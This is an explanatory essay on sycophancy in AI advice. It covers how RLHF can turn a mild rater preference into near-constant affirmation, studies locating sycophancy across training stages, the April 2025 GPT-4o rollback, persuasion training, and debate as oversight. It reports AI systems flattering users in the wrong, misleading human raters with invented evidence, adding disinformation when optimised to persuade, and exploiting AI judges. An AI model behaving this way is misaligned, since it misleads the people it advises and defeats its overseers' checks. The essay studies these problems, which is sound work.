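Differences in how much the AI flattered users may explain part of this. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies to work and personal conflicts that ranged from critical to effusive. People trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies more than critical ones, but their trust fell when the AI sided strongly with the user or glorified them. The fall was somewhat smaller in some conflicts about personal relationships. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore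 show that people trust approval more than disapproval, but not that trust keeps rising with flattery. A company that tuned a chatbot for trust might avoid gushing praise and still produce one that rarely told users they were wrong.

The original experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. All the participants were Americans, whose norms about apology and blame may differ from those elsewhere.

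### When affirmation is the right reply

A drop in willingness to apologise is only harmful if the person owed an apology. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, the Reddit votes are at least some evidence that they did. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault. The researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, and the AI approved or disapproved regardless of what the user had done. Some of the people told they were in the right presumably were, and the disapproving AI may have persuaded others to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

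In July 2026, *Science* published an exchange about the human standard. In a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments link affirming advice to people's behaviour but questioned their method. In passages quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. Meng added that reducing sycophancy might make chatbots seem less empathetic and harder to use.

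In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outside opinion, an editor and an assistant. Their baseline had been people with no stake in the conflict, because users often expect AI to be neutral. They got similar results with paid online workers as judges, and left open whether close friends would affirm people more or less.

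The response is convincing when a user asks, "Did I do anything wrong?" She has asked for a judgement, and even if most of her friends would flatter her, that would only show that flattery is common. The response is less convincing when someone wants company after a bad day. That person may not need a verdict, and a chatbot that gave one could be unhelpful and unkind.

Affirmation is right when the user acted well. Someone who feels guilty for leaving a partner who threatened them may need to hear that leaving was reasonable, and an adviser that always looked for fault would harm them. An adviser can also affirm a feeling without affirming the action. The franker reply to the user who told her friend's secret did this by acknowledging her worry.

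Advising someone is harder when the verdict depends on facts only the other person could provide. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. The chatbot would do better to say what follows if the account is accurate and ask how the partner might describe the same events. The same caution applies to criticism, because a disapproving adviser has also heard only one side.

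### Whether newer models still do it

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models released after Cheng and colleagues ran their tests: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave each model 1,000 conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, each told from both sides, and counted how often it cleared both narrators. This avoids the problem with using only guilty narrators, because random 50/50 verdicts would clear both sides only 25% of the time.

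DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of the conflicts through its programming interface, but in 43% through the consumer app. Across the four models and several kinds of social sycophancy, though, the apps were generally more sycophantic. Researchers mostly test models through programming interfaces, so published figures may understate how much flattery the public receives.

Instructions also change how often an AI clears both sides in a conflict. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an AI with a baseline persona did so in 25% of 1,591 conflicts, compared with 41% for a mildly sycophantic persona and 19% for an objective one.

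Anthropic used an automated check to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The check flagged Claude as sycophantic in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. In a test that continued conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7's rate in relationship guidance was about half that of Opus 4.6.

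These percentages are not comparable with the 51% from the Reddit posts, because most users in real conversations have probably not done something that a crowd would condemn, and because Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. The problem therefore varies a great deal between models and settings, and newer models are not necessarily franker.

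Pushback from users can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. In Anthropic's data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which the user accepted what it said. People pushed back most often when asking about relationships.

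## How approval ratings turn into trained behaviour

The usual explanation for chatbots affirming people who are in the wrong is that human raters taught them to. Raters like agreement, the reward model learns to score it highly, and training makes agreeable replies more likely. The mathematics of RLHF shows how even a mild preference among raters could have a large effect. It is less clear whether this is the main cause in practice, because researchers have recently found much of the same behaviour in models before any preference training.

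### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model gives each reply a number. Developers usually fit these numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the share of raters who prefer one reply depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

`share who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^-(reward of A - reward of B))`

Under the formula, the difference between two replies' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If the rewards are equal, raters split evenly. If raters prefer A by 60 to 40, A's reward is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

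Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to where it started. The starting model already writes fluent and mostly sensible text, and a model that chased reward without limit could lose that by exploiting quirks of the reward model. Training therefore tries to maximise

`average reward - β × divergence from the starting model`

The divergence is zero if the new model gives every reply the same probability as before, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. (It is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the starting one.) The number β sets the price of moving away. When β is small, the model can change a great deal for a small gain in reward. For any β, the best solution is

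`new probability = starting probability × e^(reward / β) / Z`

where Z is the sum of "starting probability × e^(reward / β)" over all possible replies. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

### How a 60 to 40 preference can become 96%

Suppose a user is in the wrong, like the one who told her friend's secret. The starting model affirms what she did 30% of the time and corrects her the other 70%. Raters prefer the affirming reply by 60 to 40 (all of these numbers are invented).

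Only the difference between rewards matters, so the correcting reply can have a reward of 0 and the affirming reply a reward of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. At β = 0.2, the affirming reply's starting probability is multiplied by e^(0.405/0.2), or about 7.6, and the correcting reply's by 1. That gives 2.28 and 0.70, and dividing 2.28 by their sum gives a new affirmation rate of 76%. The last column of the table shows the result if the raters had instead preferred the correction by 60 to 40.

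| β | Multiplier for the preferred reply | Affirmation rate if raters prefer affirmation | Affirmation rate if raters prefer correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% | 0.7% |

The ratings determine which reply becomes more likely, and β determines by how much. At β = 0.1, a model trained on these ratings almost always affirms the user, even though only 60% of raters preferred that reply. The 40% who wanted her to hear that she was wrong have almost no influence. A majority of 51 to 49 would have the same effect if β were 0.01. The last column shows that the formula does not inherently favour flattery, since it almost eliminates affirmation when a modest majority of raters dislike it.

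The example is heavily simplified. A real model chooses among countless replies, including warm corrections that raters might like better than either. Real training only approximates the best solution, using a reward model that is itself an approximation of the raters. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Most importantly, the example assumes that raters judged this very situation, whereas a real reward model has to generalise from other conversations, in many of which the user was right and deserved agreement.

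### When raters' bias makes a model more agreeable

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived a general condition for when training on rater preferences makes a model agree more often with users who hold a false belief. The condition depends on an average over all pairs of one reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Each pair contributes the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, with more weight given to replies that the starting model is more likely to write. If the average is above zero, agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections, and light training on that reward makes the model agree more often.

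This result assumes the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. A further theorem allows for errors, provided the raters' bias is large enough to outweigh them.

The average is over log-odds rather than votes, so an occasional strong rejection of bad affirmation can offset many mild preferences for affirmation. Suppose that raters prefer the affirming reply by 60 to 40 in nine pairs, but reject it by 99 to 1 in a tenth, perhaps because it tells the user to lie to a friend. Raters have chosen affirmation 54% of the time. But each of the nine pairs contributes only about +0.41, while the tenth contributes about -4.6, so the average is slightly below zero and affirming replies earn less reward on average.

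The effects of strong optimisation are harder to predict because they depend on the average of e^(reward / β), which a few replies with exceptionally high rewards can dominate. Training with a reward model that scores most flattery poorly might still increase flattery, if the highest-scoring replies of all are flattering.

Shapira and colleagues also tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions to which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements received a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies rose, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where endorsements had scored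 higher, and less often on the others, which supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the change. Since corrections scored higher on most questions, training with these reward models should reduce agreement with mistakes in many conversations and increase it in others.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the invented example it is ln 1.5, which cancels the affirming reply's advantage and returns the affirmation rate to 30% at every β. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all the models that agree no more often than before training, the one this penalty produces stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar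 one reduced sycophancy.

The correction does nothing about the original 30%. It also requires a way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply is hedged or accepts the user's version of events without saying so. For moral advice, it is even harder to know which users are wrong. A developer can look up the answer to a trivia question, but applying the penalty to quarrels would require one of the contested standards of rightness that ratings were supposed to replace. Penalizing all agreement would discourage the model from affirming users who acted well.

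### What raters prefer in practice

The theory predicts what follows if raters favour agreement, but it doesn't establish that they do. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked for this preference in three large collections of human choices between AI replies. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful reply. Chatbot Arena contains votes from its users. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

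An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
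| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak overall and often strongest where validation is appropriate. That is fair for the data as a whole, but moral claims in Chatbot Arena are a serious exception. The gap of +23.4 points for invalid moral claims there is the largest in the paper's main breakdown across the three collections. The 60 to 40 preference in the invented example would be a gap of 20 points if there were no ties, so its bias is about the same as these voters'.

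The difference between collections may depend on who is rating. A rater might favour agreement out of kindness to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages, as Chatbot Arena voters do. The data fit this conjecture but don't establish it, because the collections also differ in their questions, instructions and raters.

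If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will correctly reward agreement, but the reward model may learn to favour agreement even when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it, since they trained no models on the human choices.

Ratings may also be less settled than a reward model assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and often praised the reply they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant picked one answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the other as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

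The finding suggests that many preferences between replies are weak and easily influenced by how the question is put, not that 91% of ratings are wrong. Nobody swaps the labels in ordinary training, and the participants' original choices may have been sensible. People may also hold moral opinions more firmly than opinions about an unfamiliar text. In earlier experiments Wu cites on moral and political attitudes, people noticed 33% to 50% of the swaps.

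Weak preferences do not in themselves produce flattery. If a fifth of the labels in the invented example were reversed at random, the 60 to 40 majority would shrink to 56 to 44, and at β = 0.2 the model would affirm the user 59% of the time instead of 76%. The same errors would weaken a majority for correction just as much. But Wu found that reward models relied more on superficial features as more labels were reversed. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were reversed. Errors concentrated on the closest comparisons did the most damage, and moral questions probably produce many close comparisons.

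Developers might not notice the problem. Reversing 10% of labels lowered one reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of many replies was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's scores rose steadily.

### How much comes before preference training

Before developers train a model on preferences, they usually give it supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. They tested whether the models dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

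Averaged over the three tests and three models, sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was already about as high as in the finished models. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also asked for one-word verdicts on quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole. In some, voters had blamed the person who wrote the post. Others came as paired accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side.

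| Model | What the model did | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Cleared a writer whom voters blamed | 81.7% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| SmolLM3 | Cleared both sides | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 | Cleared a writer whom voters blamed | 88.4% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| OLMo 3 | Cleared both sides | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 | Cleared a writer whom voters blamed | 95.2% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
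| Tülu 3 | Cleared both sides | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

These figures clearly count against the idea that models judge quarrels impartially until training on raters' preferences biases them. Preference training made SmolLM3's verdicts much less lenient. Part of the drop in leniency came from answers with no usable verdict, which the researchers counted as not clearing the writer, but most of it remains without them.

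The evidence from Tülu 3 is weaker. It already cleared 95.2% of blamed writers after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training had almost no room to make it more lenient. The rise to 99.1% still multiplied the odds of clearing a blamed writer by about 5.5. In the invented example, the same change in odds would raise affirmation from 30% to about 70%. Tülu 3 may also simply default to "not at fault" when limited to one word. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the earliest versions of the models, which gave almost the same answer to every post.

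In longer advice to writers whom voters had blamed, Tülu 3 offered emotional validation in 56% of its replies after supervised fine-tuning and 51% after preference training, while OLMo 3's rate rose from 74% to 88%. Preference training also made both models avoid direct guidance more often, by 16 percentage points for Tülu 3 and 18 for OLMo 3. Human advisers validated the writer in 7% of their replies and avoided direct guidance in 4%. Not all of the difference between the models and the human advisers is a fault, because Li and colleagues count validation and hedging as sycophantic only when they could mislead the user.

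A study of a larger set of models suggests that different kinds of sycophancy have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Even the versions that had only learned to continue text deferred to claims in the user's message. Giving up an answer when the user objected was largely absent from those versions but appeared in every version with later training. This second pattern is closer to what happens when someone disputes a chatbot's view of a quarrel, but it could come from supervised fine-tuning rather than from training on preferences.

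### What approval can be blamed for

Supervised fine-tuning may pass on a preference for flattery from other models. The three small models imitated example replies, a sizable share of which were written by frontier models that had already been through preference training. Human approval could therefore have shaped the examples before the small models' own preference training began. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't measure this because the companies do not publish their training recipes.

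Preference training can also make a model more sycophantic even when no person has approved of flattery. Developers often use AI models to write both the preferred and the rejected replies. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 3's training process and varied which models wrote these replies. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred replies was, compared with the model that wrote the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the newly trained model became, even when the data were neutral.

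AI judges can have a similar effect if developers write their instructions carelessly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on guides for 20 such values and on guides for their opposites. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests after training on the values and 36.9% after training on the opposites. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

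Some of the behaviour depends on the information a chatbot has about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The experiment involved no further training, although earlier training had presumably made the models sensitive to information about the user.

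Even rewards for correct answers can have odd side effects. The largest increase in OLMo 3's tendency to echo users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final training stage that rewarded answers a program could check and did not use raters' preferences.

Approval is therefore one cause of sycophancy among several, and the evidence does not show that it is the main one. How much it contributes probably varies between companies, which use different ratings and optimise for them to different degrees. The three models that researchers can study this closely are small, and companies may train their largest models quite differently.

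Yang and colleagues argue that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers to users. They are right that developers choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning. But developers also choose whose ratings to collect, what to ask the raters, and how strongly to train on the answers. Users' mild preference for affirmation makes the model affirm them almost every time only if a company sets β low enough. The company would therefore share responsibility even if raters were the only source of the bias.

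### Training for warmth without ratings

People tend to like warm chatbots, so approval ratings might reward warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what happens when developers train for warmth directly, without ratings. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, without changing their meaning or factual content. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

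The researchers compared the warm and original models on questions with known answers, where a mistake could do harm. The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions:

| Questions | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which fits the harder conditions better than this average. When users added a wrong belief to the question, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, but 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the chatbot. People who ask for moral advice after a quarrel are often upset,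 so a warm model may be especially likely to mislead them.

Four further checks make it likely that warmth caused the errors:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. So training had not simply made them less capable.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
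- The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Compared with the originals, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.
- Instructing three models to be warm, without any new training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The comparison with cold training is the most informative because it rules out the possibility that any extra training on these conversations would have caused the errors. But the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

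These results suggest that models learn warmth and agreement together, perhaps because people being kind often soften or withhold hard truths in the models' training text. They don't show that a warm reply must be less truthful. The main tests involved facts rather than moral judgements, and Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that warm models giving personal advice affirm people more when they should not.

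The experiment shows that a company can produce a flattering chatbot without using any ratings, just by aiming for a friendly style. But if raters reward warmth, their approval could still increase sycophancy indirectly, even if they never prefer a false statement to a true one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, then withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

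OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

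The reward formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal favours correction by 0.4 and the thumbs ratings favour affirmation by 0.4. Training will reduce affirmation as long as the primary signal has more than half the weight, and increase it once the thumbs ratings do, even if neither signal changes. A developer who tested each signal separately could miss their combined effect, and OpenAI says each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

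The episode is the best public evidence that approval ratings can make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

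Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no other reason to hold back the update, and released it because of the positive signals from users. So even if the thumbs ratings had played no part in training, user approval would still have led the company to choose the more sycophantic version.

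OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April because of what it had seen by then. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when tests with users look good.

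## The parallel with training for persuasiveness

Developers who train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings and researchers who train a model to change people's minds both reward replies for their effect on readers. A reply can have more effect because its content is better or because its presentation is more convincing, and the reward is the same either way. Much of the research on persuasion concerns factual claims, so researchers can count how often the convincing replies were wrong.

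### Convincing raters of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People with relevant experience judged whether the models' output from before and after this training was correct, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

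Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but it barely changed how many were correct. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% in the reading task, when the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the programming task. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

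Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 87% no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passages. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters cannot check everything. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary practice.

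The flaw makes the experiment less relevant to well-run factual training, but arguably more relevant to moral advice. If neither the model nor the reward model has the information that would settle a question, training can improve little except how convincing the answer sounds. A chatbot given one side of a quarrel is often in this position. It has no record of what the friend said when she confided in the user, and neither does a rater who reads the conversation later. But missing information doesn't always make a model misleading. When the critics shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, its answers stayed close to guesswork but didn't get worse as its reward rose.

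### Persuading voters and customers

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average.

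One of the methods closely resembles RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. The table compares this method with others.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate |
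|---|---|---|
| Choose replies with the persuasion reward model (open models) | +2.32 | Down 2.22 percentage points |
| Imitate the most persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | Up 4.89 percentage points |
| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | Down 12.53 percentage points |
| Tell the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | 62% instead of 78% for the newer GPT-4o |
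| Tailor the arguments to the individual | +0.43 | Not given |
| Use ten times as much computing power in the initial training | +1.59 | Higher in larger models that had the same later training |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between them to OpenAI's later training. That training and the choice of prompt mattered much more than tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have feared most.

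The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and a larger share of these claims were wrong. With the most persuasive combination of settings, the models moved opinions by 15.9 points and made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate.

The errors appear to be a by-product of this style rather than the reason it persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. A chatbot that made just as many claims, all of them true, might have been equally persuasive. Larger models with the same later training were both more persuasive and more accurate, so persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict, but the reward model did not reward accuracy.

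El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern when they trained two small models to win over audiences as sellers, political candidates and social media users. Another model simulated the audiences, playing 20 people who chose between pairs of messages. After training, one model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80. Problems of this kind became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

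The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is correct but obscures how rare disinformation remained. The second model's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. In sales, the first model misrepresented products more often after training but sold almost no more of them. Real people preferred the second model's sales pitches after training in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but El and Zou did not run this check for politics or social media.

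### Changing moral judgements

Moral judgements may be harder to change than opinions on policy. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes that dilemmas make people weigh competing principles, and that reasoned arguments without emotional resonance often fail because intuition strongly influences moral judgement. Appealing to people's values doesn't reliably solve this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. These models were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

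Short conversations with a chatbot can have a large effect on people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgements and four with one that did not. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, and the other did not change their judgements. Participants did not realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated the two as equally likable and convincing. A developer who looked only at those ratings would not have known that one chatbot was changing people's moral judgements.

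The sample was small, and how severely people would punish the wrongdoer did not shift. The effect was also stronger two weeks later, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Other researchers should replicate the moral result before anyone relies on its size.

Models are now very good at persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters, on social and political issues. The AI was more persuasive.

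This skill would be less worrying if people could tell when a model was arguing for something false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that they often can't. When people were unsure of an answer, models argued for falsehoods as successfully as for truths. Models were less successful with falsehoods only when people were already confident of the truth. Being right also helped the models less than it helped human persuaders. Someone who asks a chatbot "Did I do anything wrong?" is probably unsure, so they may be easy to persuade either way.

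### Why an opponent matters

Making a model more persuasive can also help people find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. In a debate, two models defended opposite answers. In a "consultancy", the judge could question a single model that defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% without help.

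The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues later used much the same method for political persuasion. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the lone consultants did.

This is probably because an opponent makes false answers harder to defend. If a debater leaves out an awkward passage, the other debater can quote it. A consultant faces only the judge's questions, and a judge who has not read the story may not know what to ask. When human judges chose the wrong answer in a consultancy, it was most often because they had failed to get the important quotations from a consultant defending it.

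The opponent was one safeguard, and software that marked which quotations came from the story was another. Khan and colleagues warn that without the software, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

Later tests broadly support the advantage of debate over a lone adviser, but they also show its limits:

- Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates instead of only selecting their best arguments. AI judges became more accurate. Training lone consultants to persuade brought no such improvement.
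- *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate beat consultancy. But it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see the same information as the debaters.
- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser slightly reduced it.
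- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a critic agree or disagree with a model's answer to a coding or logic problem. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what it said.
- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. With two possible answers, 57.6% is still not far above guessing. The results for AI judges were mixed.

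Carro and colleagues also describe recent work in which training models to debate improved their mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses. Having an opponent makes it harder for a model to mislead the judge, but not impossible.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel hears no opponent. The user who told her friend's secret, for example, doesn't hear the friend's side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The comparison isn't exact, because a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, while a sycophantic chatbot tends to defend whatever the user already believes. Such a chatbot is therefore most likely to mislead the users who most need correction.

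A second chatbot could argue the friend's case and point out that the user never asked permission, but it would have no record of the friendship to quote from and could only guess at what the friend had wanted. Debates on subjective questions have another problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue better for positions they already favour. The view that training instilled in the model may therefore win a moral debate even if it is wrong, and there would be no answer key to reveal the mistake.

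### How moral feedback differs from factual feedback

Researchers could measure the gap between persuasion and accuracy in these experiments because they knew the answers or could check the claims. They could also reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did so, the model was right more often, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. Developers can't do this for most quarrels, which have no agreed answer. They can count only the errors they can identify without a moral theory, such as giving two sides incompatible verdicts.

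The lack of an answer key also weakens the case against raters. Khan and colleagues' judges had not read the story, so they had to rely mostly on how convincing an argument sounded. An impartial person who knows all the facts of a quarrel has much of what she needs to judge it, so if she finds a moral argument convincing, that is some evidence that the argument is good. The analogy with factual persuasion therefore weakens as raters become more impartial and better informed, for example by hearing both sides.

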